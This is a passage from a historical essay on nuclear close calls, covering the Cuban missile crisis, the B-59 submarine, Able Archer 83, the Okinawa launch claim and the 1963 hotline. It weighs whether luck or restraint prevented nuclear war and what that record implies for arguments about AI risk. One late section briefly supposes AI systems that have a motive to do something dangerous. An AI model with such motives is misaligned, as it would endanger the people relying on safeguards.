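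Khrushchev's government also tried to keep its nuclear weapons in Cuba under control. In September, officials in Moscow drafted an order to let the Soviet commander on the island, General Issa Pliyev, use tactical weapons on his own authority, but the defence minister declined to sign it. On 22 and 25 October the minister cabled Pliyev to forbid any nuclear use without explicit authorisation from Moscow.

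Some of these careful decisions had dangerous side effects. The blockade brought 183 American ships, including eight aircraft carriers, into waters that Soviet submarines were entering. The sociologist Andreas Glaeser (2025) argues that both leaders quickly had trouble controlling their forces once military units moved from peacetime routine into the field, while each believed that the other still controlled his. This belief was dangerous because a leader who held it could mistake an accident by the other side's forces for a deliberate act.

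### Two spy planes and 98 warheads

On 27 October an American U-2 flying near the North Pole strayed over Siberia because the northern lights had blinded the pilot and his compass was unreliable so close to the pole. According to a news report carried by the National Security Archive, American fighters took off to protect him. Ground crews had fitted the fighters with nuclear air-to-air missiles as a matter of routine after the alert level rose, but the Joint Chiefs did not know this when they ordered the fighters up. The U-2 got home without a fight, though neither leader had done anything to keep the two sides' aircraft apart. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have taken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

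The same day, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Pliyev had told his forces not to fire on American aircraft without his approval, though they could defend themselves if attacked. When the plane appeared, he was away from his command post, and his subordinates had only minutes to decide whether an American air campaign had begun. Two Soviet generals gave the order to fire. The Joint Chiefs assumed that Moscow had escalated on purpose.

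Washington also did not know what weapons an invasion force would face. By the National Security Archive's count, the Soviet Union had shipped 98 tactical nuclear warheads to Cuba: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. They stayed on the island for 59 days, from 4 October to 1 December. According to the Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), American intelligence never detected them. Kennedy therefore had to weigh his generals' advice to invade without knowing about the warheads, which were the strongest reason to reject it.

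### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had left the Kola Bay on 1 October for the Cuban port of Mariel. Burr and Blanton (2002) report in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that each carried one nuclear torpedo with a yield of about 15 kilotons, close to that of the Hiroshima bomb. The American sailors hunting the submarines did not know about these torpedoes. They had orders to signal the submarines to surface, without attacking them, by dropping practice depth charges about the size of hand grenades.

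Washington sent Moscow a description of the practice-charge signals on 24 October. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the submarine commanders said in later interviews that they never received it, although the magazine Peace News writes that it reached B-59. The signals may also have been louder than Washington intended. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, recalled that his crew resented having to use only practice charges. They packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which kept the grenades from exploding until they had sunk close to the submarine.

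The best-known account of what happened on board comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes nearly flat batteries, temperatures of 45 to 50 degrees and officers on duty fainting one after another. The explosions felt like sitting in a metal barrel while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. After about four hours, a stronger blast shook the boat. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. He ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, and shouted that war might already have started above them. He then controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was also aboard.

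In his only known public statement, a 1997 talk that appears in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov placed the danger later, after B-59 had surfaced at night among American warships. He said that aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, dazzled the men with searchlights and fired their cannon. The captain might instinctively have ordered an emergency dive, and once the boat was under water nobody would have stopped to ask whether the plane had been shooting at it or past it. Arkhipov did not describe doing anything himself, but said that the captain was too shocked by the light to give any order, and that when he could see again it was clear that the plane was firing alongside.

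Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a third version to Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive in 2012. He also said the submarine was on the surface during the incident, but in his account Savitsky did give the order. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Ketov said Savitsky thought war had begun, called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky could not get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

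Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded one of the boat's torpedo units, also recalled the blocked passage. Peace News summarises his account from the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*. In this version, Savitsky reached the control room and ordered preparations to fire at the destroyer *Cony*, while the signals officer got stuck behind him with his searchlight. Arkhipov was therefore still above when the *Cony*'s captain had a sailor flash an apology for the aircraft's behaviour. Arkhipov shouted down to stop. Leonenko and the navigator, Viktor Mikhailov, also remembered an earlier order to ready the torpedo while the boat was submerged. This fits Orlov's story, so there may have been two dangerous moments that night.

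Savitsky's authority to fire is just as uncertain. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) retells the popular version, in which a captain needed the consent of all three senior officers on board, but notes that the details are controversial. Savranskaya has also said that two other officers would have had to confirm the order. But the National Security Archive's researchers found that the captains had spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an attack holed the hull. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis* (2002), the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi wrote that only a direct order from the defence minister could authorise the torpedo's use. Orlov described a consultation but did not mention a vote or veto.

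These witnesses were recalling one night after three decades or more, and some of them had reasons to slant their accounts. The commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962 and tried to suppress it for almost forty years. Arkhipov gave his talk in anger at a newspaper article he considered part of a campaign against the Soviet armed forces. In 2002 the other submarine commanders did not believe that Savitsky had ordered anyone to assemble the torpedo, but Ketov, one of those commanders, said ten years later that Savitsky had given the order. Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov were aboard but did not see the exchange on the conning tower, and Ketov was on a different submarine.

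Savitsky probably gave some order about the nuclear torpedo, but whether he meant to fire it is much less clear. The National Interest's *En Route to Cuba, a Russian Submarine Almost Destroyed the World* notes that the warhead needed preparation and that some people think he only lost his temper for a moment. An episode on another of the submarines, B-130, is also a reason for caution about his intent. Its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his crew to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. The officer responsible for the weapon warned that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters, and then fainted. Shumkov told his subordinates that he did not intend to use it, "because we would go up with it if we did".

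### Luck as the absence of control

In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas (2020) defines nuclear luck as avoiding an unwanted nuclear explosion for some reason other than the success of methods of control. The reason may be independent of those methods, like an officer stuck on a stairway, or it may be a failure of the methods themselves. If Ketov was right, Savitsky's order did not reach the torpedo officer, and a chain of command that worked as intended would have delivered it.

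On this definition, a helpful event counts as luck if nobody's safeguards produced it, even if it was likely to happen. The dispute over the three officers therefore matters. If Soviet rules gave Arkhipov a veto, his intervention was a safeguard working as intended, even if he was also an unusually calm man. If he had no formal say and was aboard only because the brigade's staff had to travel on one of the boats, it was luck that he was there to intervene.

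Pelopidas argues more broadly that when a crisis ends well, people tend to conclude that leaders had it under control, and then expect leaders to control the next one. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he traces this overconfidence to failures to learn from past nuclear crises and regards it as a danger in itself. He studied how French officials had interpreted the Cuban crisis because some of the sources of overconfidence were acute in France. He also disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. If he is right, other leaders in another crisis may not be as afraid as those of 1962 were.

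Some of the participants also credited luck. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said they had avoided war because "we lucked out, absolutely lucked out, on both sides". The former secretary of state Dean Acheson, who had advised Kennedy during the crisis, wrote in *Esquire* in 1969 that the outcome was "plain dumb luck". The two men meant nearly opposite things by luck. Acheson had favoured an air strike. He thought the blockade was a gamble that gave the Soviet Union time to finish the missiles, and that it had succeeded only because Khrushchev lost his nerve. McNamara had supported the blockade, and came to believe that both governments had been losing control of events. Their shared use of the word is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since the luck Acheson meant was largely Khrushchev's decision to back down.

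Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen reported after the crisis that Kennedy had put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at "between one in three and even". Such a war might not have become nuclear. The estimate is better evidence of the risk Kennedy believed he was taking than of the actual risk. He did not know about the torpedoes or the tactical warheads, so he probably underestimated how soon a war would have turned nuclear. He also could not be sure how badly Khrushchev wanted to avoid a war, so he may have overestimated how likely one was to start.

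In *The Danger of False Peril*, Stigler (2016) asks whether the missiles in Cuba justified Kennedy's gamble. The Soviet Union had 3,322 nuclear warheads in 1962 and about 45,000 by 1986, and the United States lived with the larger number. If it could also have lived with some missiles in Cuba, Kennedy showed restraint only within a confrontation that he did not need to start. This argument relies heavily on hindsight, since nobody in 1962 knew that the later Soviet build-up would pass without war. Kennedy also wondered whether Congress would impeach him if he did nothing. But the argument is a useful correction to accounts that begin on 16 October and give both leaders full credit for ending the crisis.

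### The case that the leaders would have held back

People who reject luck as the explanation can point out that none of these incidents could have started a nuclear war without further decisions, and that the two men who would have made the main ones strongly opposed war. Kennedy had recently read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of how European governments blundered into the First World War, and throughout the crisis he spoke of not letting events get out of control. In the recordings of 27 October he repeatedly brings up the missiles in Turkey and doubts that he could justify a war over them. Khrushchev had far fewer weapons that could reach the United States than Kennedy had to use against him, and he gave way within a week of the speech announcing the blockade.

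Kennedy's and Khrushchev's behaviour that Saturday is better evidence than their intentions. It was the one day when incidents reached both leaders, and neither escalated in response. ExComm had earlier agreed that if the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, American aircraft would attack the missile site responsible. When a U-2 was shot down, Kennedy held off. Hatfield thinks that this decision may by itself have prevented nuclear war. When Kennedy heard about the American plane over Siberia, he remarked that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. He was ready to believe that the flight was a mistake. Khrushchev complained about it but did not treat it as the start of an attack.

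Many of the people below Kennedy and Khrushchev were cautious too. Burr and Blanton describe the Soviet submarine commanders as highly disciplined and unlikely to use nuclear weapons deliberately. One of them, Shumkov, realized that his torpedo would destroy his own boat. Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads in Cuba, later said that using the tactical weapons would have been "the beginning of the end" and that only madmen could unleash a nuclear war. Kennedy and Khrushchev also had more time than a president facing a missile alarm. Neither had to fire within minutes or lose his forces, and a single explosion at sea would have left both arsenals intact.

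This reply refutes the claim that one captain's bad temper would certainly have ended civilisation. It shows much less about how likely escalation was, because the leaders' restraint had faced only fairly mild tests, such as the death of one American airman. Kennedy had not ruled out attacking the anti-aircraft sites if the Soviets fired on another plane. An introduction to the Cuban documents carried by the National Security Archive also describes Fidel Castro as an independent variable in the crisis, including in the decisions to fire on aircraft on its most dangerous day. Castro had written to Khrushchev urging him to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded.

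### If the torpedo had been fired

If Savitsky had fired at the *Cony* or the carrier *Randolph*, the explosion would have killed hundreds or thousands of American sailors. It would probably also have killed his own crew, leaving nobody on the submarine to explain that he had acted without orders. Officials in Washington would have had to guess whether he had orders, and the Joint Chiefs had guessed wrong about the U-2 over Cuba a few hours earlier. Those officials would also have only just learned that the submarines carried nuclear weapons.

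Burr and Blanton state that the United States would have made a "nuclear counter-response" to a Soviet nuclear torpedo, whether it was fired on purpose or by accident. American carriers had nuclear depth charges aboard, so the first reply could have been to destroy the other submarines, which would have kept the fighting at sea. Khrushchev would have had every reason to disown the attack and offer almost anything to stop the fighting from spreading. But the two capitals did not yet have a direct line, so his message would have taken hours to arrive. Meanwhile, Kennedy's military advisers would have been urging him to attack Cuba.

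Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that a chain of inadvertent developments at sea could have brought on global nuclear war. That was possible, but it is hard to make a stronger claim. Some nuclear exchange at sea seems likely if the torpedo had gone off. Before cities were bombed, at least one leader would have had to abandon an aim he had held all week, though he would have been deciding after a nuclear attack, with his officials telling him that the other side had chosen war.

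### If the United States had invaded

An invasion could have happened without anyone disobeying orders. On 27 October the Joint Chiefs recommended air strikes followed by an invasion, and Kennedy overruled them. If Khrushchev had held out for several more days, or the Soviets had shot down more aircraft, Kennedy might have accepted the Chiefs' advice. He could have done so while wholly opposed to nuclear war, because he believed he would be starting a conventional war.

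If the United States had invaded, Soviet forces on the island would have had tactical nuclear weapons close to the landing beaches and to the American naval base at Guantánamo. Hatfield writes that Pliyev had permission to use them if American troops came ashore, but the unsigned order and the two cables from Moscow show that he did not. His men also stored the warheads apart from the missiles. Both were real barriers to using the weapons, and both remained in place throughout the crisis.

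An invasion would have put Soviet control of the nuclear weapons under far greater strain. Bombing might have cut Pliyev off from Moscow, and his officers would have had to choose between obeying the cables and saving the weapons and their own lives. The U-2 incident is a warning because two generals had bent a standing order when they could not reach their commander and thought an attack might be starting. In Havana in 1992, McNamara learned of the tactical warheads and said nobody should imagine that the United States would have refrained from using nuclear weapons if its troops had been attacked with them.

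This second counterfactual weakens the idea that restraint made the world safe more than the first does. If the torpedo had been fired, the leaders' wish to avoid war would at least have worked against escalation. But a president with the same wish could have ordered an invasion that led to nuclear war, because he lacked a fact. Kennedy avoided this partly because he was cautious about any attack on Cuba and partly because of the timing of Khrushchev's offer.

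### Dividing the credit

The outcome of the crisis cannot be neatly divided into a share due to restraint and a share due to chance, because the probabilities involved multiply. Suppose that an incident had one chance in five of leading to a nuclear explosion, and that the leaders would then have had one chance in five of failing to stop the escalation. The risk of full nuclear war from that incident would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If either the explosion or the escalation after it had been certain, the risk would have been 20 per cent. In this example, restraint and chance each reduced the risk to a fifth of what it would otherwise have been, so neither deserves more of the credit.

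In the actual crisis, control and luck also affected each other. Because of good luck at sea, Kennedy never had to respond to a nuclear attack, so nobody knows how much restraint he would have shown after one. Restraint in turn reduced the number of chances for bad luck, because a blockade exposed fewer people to violent mistakes than an invasion would have, and a quick settlement ended the exposure sooner. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, who have written on the psychology of nuclear brinkmanship, note that leaders can overreact to chance events and that people differ in how well they control their emotions when provoked. Whether an accident leads to disaster can therefore depend on which leader is responding to it.

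Even Kennedy's restraint may count as luck from a wider point of view. Hatfield applies the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea of constitutive luck, which is luck in what sort of person someone is, to Kennedy's convictions. Kennedy controlled his own decisions, but the rest of the world did not, and citizens who owed their safety to his judgement could not have counted on having a president with that judgement. Most of his military advisers wanted to attack, and he had won the presidency by about a fifth of one per cent of the popular vote.

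The settlement itself seems to have owed most to restraint. Kennedy and Khrushchev looked for a way out, made concessions that could have badly damaged them at home, and refused to treat the day's incidents as reasons for war. Chance mattered most where they had no control, on B-59 and over Siberia, and in keeping an uninformed president from having to decide about an invasion a few days later. Luck alone would probably not have been enough that Saturday, because the Joint Chiefs already had a war plan and could cite a pilot's death to justify it. But with worse luck, the two leaders would have had to show restraint in circumstances that no leader has yet faced.

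## How close the close calls came

Few historians doubt that the Cuban missile crisis was dangerous. They disagree much more about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983. Some believe Soviet leaders nearly mistook it for the start of a nuclear attack, others that no senior official in Moscow was seriously worried. People who think the world survived the Cold War by luck often cite Able Archer, so if Soviet leaders were never really alarmed, they lose one of their best-known examples.

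### The exercise

Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. It was a command-post exercise, in which staff officers practised decisions and exchanged messages without moving armies. In 1983 it came at the end of Autumn Forge, a series of larger manoeuvres with real troops. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020) summarises that year's script. In it, proxy wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen drew in the superpowers. Soviet troops invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November they entered West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO replied with nuclear strikes on East European cities and, when those failed to stop the advance, with an all-out attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013), the players carried out this last round on the morning of 11 November, and the exercise ended.

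Tensions were also high outside the exercise that autumn. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and Soviet officials said the new American missiles due in Western Europe could reach Moscow. Soviet planners also knew that an exercise can hide an attack, because they had used exercises to cover sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Some of Able Archer was new, although people who think the danger was small call it routine. According to a British intelligence report of March 1984, republished by the National Security Archive, NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the imaginary forces had started at General Alert. In 1983, messages sent before the exercise moved them there from normal readiness one phase at a time, as in a real mobilisation. *The 1983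 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Earlier in Autumn Forge, 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in radio silence. However, the White House kept President Ronald Reagan, his vice president and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal.

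### The search for signs of a surprise attack

The alarming account of Able Archer began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He described a Soviet intelligence programme called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", meant to detect Western preparations for a first strike. Officers abroad were to look for signs such as unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives, mass slaughter of livestock and museums closing to evacuate their contents. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November 1983 he saw an urgent telegram from Moscow reporting an alert at American bases. He concluded that the KGB feared the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

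RYaN could have reinforced the fears behind it, because KGB posts had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it, and headquarters could then treat the reports as confirmation. The KGB also ran a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength using 40,000 weighted factors. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the model was supposed to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that striking first might be justified.

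Miles found in East German files that RYaN was far less advanced than this suggests. In 1983 it belonged to a KGB research institute, and intelligence officers were still arguing over which signs to include. They did not settle the final list of 292 signs until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the central decisions about the programme had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, thought RYaN was a waste of time, and Gordievsky himself later said that Soviet professionals did not take it seriously.

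An unfinished system can still spread alarm, and the KGB had begun sending collection orders to some foreign posts in February 1983. But it is hard to believe that Soviet leaders would have started a nuclear war based on findings from a programme its own managers did not yet trust.

### What Soviet forces did

The best evidence of alarm comes from American signals intelligence, not from Gordievsky, who knew nothing about a military alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe during the exercise, described this intelligence in a memo as he retired in January 1989. State Department historians published the memo in 2021, in an *Editorial Note* to their official history.

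On the evening of 2 November the Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within thirty minutes. If they all complied, at least 108 aircraft were waiting with weapons aboard. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem, and Perroots's analysts inferred that its crews were loading a combination of weapons they had never carried before. A December report, drawing on a slower source, added that the Soviet air army in Poland had also gone on alert on orders from the head of the Soviet air forces, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

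The Advisory Board's review, as Jones and colleagues quote it, mentions helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. It also reports more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights and a halt to all other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat.

The alert was unusual but limited. CIA staff who commented on Perroots's memo noted that no other Soviet strategic forces adopted such a posture. According to Miles, some long-range missile bases did raise their alert level and practise launches, but they stayed well below the level required for war. Officers there heard that the reason was the 7 November holiday marking the Bolshevik Revolution.

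On 5 November Perroots's commander, General Billy Minter, asked him whether American forces should raise their alert level. Perroots advised against it because he had too little evidence. He had not yet heard about the air army in Poland, and he later wrote that he was uncertain what he would have recommended if he had. The CIA staff called his position a paradox, because he believed he had made the right judgement for the wrong reasons. This was luck in Pelopidas's sense, since a gap in American intelligence helped make the decision safe. Perroots did not disobey anyone, because his job was to advise Minter, who was free to raise the alert level or leave it alone.

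### Whether Moscow expected an attack

Perroots's memo led the Advisory Board, an independent body that advised the president on intelligence, to review the episode. Its members and staff read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. In 1984 the CIA and other American intelligence agencies had told Reagan that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The Board rejected this as far too confident. It concluded that Soviet leaders had probably feared an American first strike, possibly under cover of an exercise, and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". Jones and colleagues regard the review as the strongest evidence that the danger was real, since only the Board's staff had access to all the American intelligence files.

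Those files were also the review's weakness. The Board interviewed American and British officials, and intercepted orders show what air crews did but not why. Knowing this, the Board recommended using the opening of the Iron Curtain to question Soviet officials.

Miles relied on Warsaw Pact files and witnesses. East German officers knew Able Archer's script in advance, and wrote that its nuclear escalation served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak military's account of the exercise is little more than a page long. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. The Soviet General Staff listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and expected to recognise a real order. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had held an emergency meeting the day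 after the airliner was shot down, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mainly with domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said that the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention.

This is good evidence that Soviet leaders neither expected an attack nor considered striking first. It is weaker evidence about the air force, whose commanders could have been worried without telling the Politburo. Miles thinks the alert was a wary rival's normal response to a large exercise. His best argument is that commanders who feared an attack would have been unlikely to end the alert on 9 November, when the exercise's script turned to nuclear use and a real attack would have been easiest to hide. But according to the Board, most Soviet aircraft stayed on the ground until the 10th. If that is right, his argument is much weaker.

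A confidential article in the Soviet General Staff's journal also complicates Miles's case. In February 1984 a Colonel Levadov wrote that NATO's exercises of the previous year had been so realistic that they were difficult to tell from preparations for large-scale aggression. He was writing for Soviet officers, so the article is hard to dismiss as propaganda for Western readers. But he described how an exercise might deceive those officers, and did not say that anyone had mistaken Able Archer for an attack.

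The Board and Miles were also answering different questions. The Board wanted analysts to weigh each interpretation by its probability and by the harm that could follow from wrongly rejecting it. A one-in-ten chance that Soviet leaders were truly afraid could then matter more to a president than a nine-in-ten chance that they were bluffing. This is sensible advice for a government, but it does not make the frightening interpretation more likely. The Board could be right that the intelligence agencies were overconfident even if Miles is right that Moscow expected no attack.

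The State Department's historians concluded that Soviet forces "unquestionably" reacted differently to Able Archer than to earlier exercises, and that the reason remains unclear. The evidence best fits a real and unusual precaution by the Soviet air forces, with no Soviet leader planning to strike. For the exercise to end in nuclear war, NATO would probably have had to respond with its own alert, Soviet commanders would have had to mistake that alert for an attack, and ailing leaders who had shown no interest in the exercise would have had to order a first strike. Able Archer therefore came much less close to nuclear war than the worst moments of October 1962 did.

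### What the Soviet archives could settle

The KGB has never given scholars general access to its archives. Miles used the files of Soviet allies instead, but Moscow did not tell its allies everything. Several documents would help if they exist. The telegram Gordievsky remembered would show what the KGB told its officers abroad, but no copy has turned up. The air force's alert order might explain the alert. Records of the same units from earlier Novembers would show whether they always armed aircraft around the holiday. Notes of what the defence minister told Yuri Andropov, the bedridden Soviet leader, would show whether anyone had raised the exercise with him.

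No archive could establish how Soviet commanders would have reacted if Perroots had recommended an alert, because they never had to decide. Officers who were calm about an exercise might have been much less calm if the Americans had started arming aircraft in response to the arming of Soviet ones.

A close call can also change policy even if it wasn't very close. In *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Kalanyos (2026) argues that the scares of 1983 made decision-makers more careful. In June 1984, Reagan read a CIA summary of the warning signs and called the events "really scary." But his former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled in 1988 that Reagan had long planned to turn to diplomacy and that the war scare was not the reason.

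### Lucky or prudent

Scholars disagree in the same way about the record as a whole. Lewis and colleagues include Able Archer among their thirteen cases of near nuclear use, and conclude that the world has been lucky. They write that individuals "saved the day" on several occasions, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance". Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were, with rare exceptions, responsible and careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

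Lewis and colleagues praise the people involved, as does Tertrais, but they disagree about whether anyone was entitled to rely on those people. Lewis and colleagues see a few individuals making up for a dangerous system, while Tertrais sees caution as normal among people who handle nuclear weapons. The claim about disobedience is probably too strong, because Perroots did not disobey anyone and historians still cannot say what Soviet rules allowed Arkhipov to do aboard his submarine.

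Part of the difference comes from the choice of cases. Lewis and colleagues looked for incidents in which people considered using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. They left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they thought deliberate manoeuvring had driven it. Such a list is bound to be alarming, and it leaves out the thousands of warnings that officers easily dismissed. Tertrais started from alleged crises, which were bound to include many events that were not crises.

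Even if most of the incidents were very unlikely to lead to nuclear war, the total risk could have been high. Suppose that 48 of Tertrais's 49 cases each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in nuclear war, and the other had a one-in-five chance. Those 48 would be "very distant", but the chance of at least one war would still be about 20 per cent. The total risk therefore depends far more on the few most dangerous incidents than on the typical one.

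The verdicts also depend on how near to disaster an incident must come to count as "close". If the word applies only when a leader was about to order a launch, it excludes every false alarm from 1979 to 1995. Lewis and colleagues also measure risk by combining probability with consequences, so they can call the risk high while accepting that the probability is low. Tertrais's "distant" describes only the probability. Both descriptions could fit a one per cent chance of nuclear war, which most people would consider distant but still intolerable.

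### The Okinawa launch order

Much of the evidence about close calls is testimony given decades later. An extreme case is the story of John Bordne, a former American missile technician on Okinawa, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published in 2015. Bordne said that in the early hours of 28 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, his crew received a properly coded order to launch its nuclear cruise missiles. The senior officer at the site, Captain William Bassett, became suspicious because the alert level had not risen as it should have before a launch, and because most of his crew's targets were not in the Soviet Union. By Bordne's account, a lieutenant in charge of other missiles wanted to obey, and Bassett sent armed men to shoot him if he tried. Bassett then telephoned for clarification, and his superiors told the crews to stand down.

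If this is true, it came closer to a nuclear launch than any of the false alarms. But Bassett had died before the story appeared, and no public document confirms it. A Japanese journalist had found a second veteran whose account agreed with Bordne's but who would not let his name be printed. The military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* then interviewed other men who had served with the missiles on Okinawa, and they denied that it had happened.

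Their denials do not disprove the story, since men at other sites might not have known and the relevant logs could still be secret. But the evidence is much weaker than for the incident on the submarine B-59, which has several named witnesses. The Okinawa story is a reason to look for the message logs, but for now it should not be counted as a near miss.

Late testimony can also make an event seem safer than it was. A Soviet marshal accused Gordievsky of inventing his account to improve his standing in the West, and Gordievsky did have something to gain. But retired Soviet generals also had reasons to deny that a NATO exercise had frightened them, and Miles relies heavily on interviews from 2007. Documents from the time deserve more weight than Gordievsky's account or the generals' denials.

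### The wider sceptics and the problem of secrecy

Some scholars doubt that the long history of alarm about nuclear weapons was justified. In *Atomic Obsession* (2009), the political scientist John Mueller argues that nuclear weapons have had little influence on history and were not needed to prevent a third world war. He thinks public fear rose and fell with political tension much more than with the size of the arsenals, and that efforts to stop the spread of the weapons have killed more people than the bombs did.

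Mueller's view implies that the superpowers had little reason to fight in the first place. He may be too confident, since the memory of one devastating world war did not prevent another. His view also only partly addresses the fear of close calls, because leaders who want peace may still retaliate if they believe missiles are on the way.

In *How Dangerous?*, the historian Francis Gavin (2020) argues that American fear of nuclear weapons has grown out of proportion to a shrinking threat. He writes that the Cuban crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war. But he accepts that the costly policies he questions might have prevented a catastrophe. In his view, nobody knows why there has been no thermonuclear war, and he points out that historians have not even agreed on what caused the First World War. Gavin therefore supports neither the claim that prudent people kept the world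 safe nor the claim that the world was lucky.

The main reply to the sceptics is that secrecy hides close calls. Someone who assessed the Cuban crisis in 1985 from public sources would not have known about the tactical warheads on the island or the quarrel aboard B-59, and so would have judged the crisis less dangerous than it was. Lewis and colleagues found no incidents involving China or North Korea, but they warn that this reflects how little those governments reveal. Officials may not know the facts either. When James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's defence secretary, examined the American war plans, he was stunned to find that they still called for the rigid, massive attack that everyone thought the Kennedy administration had discarded.

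Governments can also withdraw what they have released. The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* reports that the official history containing Perroots's memo disappeared from the department's website in 2022 and returned in January 2025 without those fifteen pages. The department told the *Washington Post* that courts had upheld withholding the information, but the National Security Archive says the lawsuit concerned only an original copy of the memo.

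Secrecy also makes some incidents look worse than they were. While the files are closed, nobody can refute a dramatic story, and later writers repeat it until it seems to have many sources. Miles traces most of the case that Able Archer was a close call to four versions of Gordievsky's recollections. The possibility of hidden incidents is a good reason to be less certain about the risk, but it doesn't make any particular story more credible. Hidden cases might outnumber exaggerated ones, but nobody can tell without access to the closed files.

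### What the argument about AI loses

If the sceptics are right, people who say that humanity survived the nuclear age by luck lose much of their evidence. There would have been fewer moments when a single decision or accident could have caused a catastrophe, so it would be harder to present the nuclear age as a run of narrow escapes that nobody should want to repeat with AI.

If few of the close calls were serious, the nuclear record is also less reassuring, because the barriers against disaster had few chances to fail. Suppose weak barriers fail in one serious test out of ten and strong ones in one out of a hundred. Weak barriers would survive thirteen serious tests about 25 per cent of the time and strong ones about 88 per cent, so a clean record would be about three and a half times as likely with strong barriers. If only three of the thirteen tests were serious, the figures would be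 73 and 97 per cent, and a clean record would be only about a third more likely with strong barriers.

The damage to the optimist's case depends on why the incidents were not close. If Tertrais is right that careful people stopped errors early, the optimist can still credit human caution, though that success is little evidence of what happens after caution fails. Mueller's explanation helps the optimist less. If the superpowers stayed at peace mainly because neither wanted a war, their institutions had an easier task than it appears. The comparison with AI would then hold only if nobody, including the AI systems themselves, had a strong motive to do the dangerous thing, which people who fear misaligned AI doubt.

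Few of the sceptics would remove the Cuban missile crisis from the list of close calls. If most of the other cases were removed, the record would depend heavily on that one severe test and on two leaders who did not want a war.

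## What ordinary institutions fixed and failed to fix

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. Eight months later, the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link. This was a narrow, cheap fix made after a scare, which is how muddling through is supposed to work. If the nuclear record contains many such fixes, they are evidence, beyond the absence of a nuclear war, that humanity has a lasting capacity to handle this kind of danger. But some fixes took decades, and some of the worst hazards were never fixed.

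### Hotlines and launch notices

The hotline of June 1963 carried typed messages, not speech. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft suddenly heading toward the fighting were going to help the ship. The hotline is less useful against a false alarm, because officers have to judge a warning within minutes. A leader who believes that missiles are coming also has little reason to trust a reassuring message from the country that seems to have fired them.

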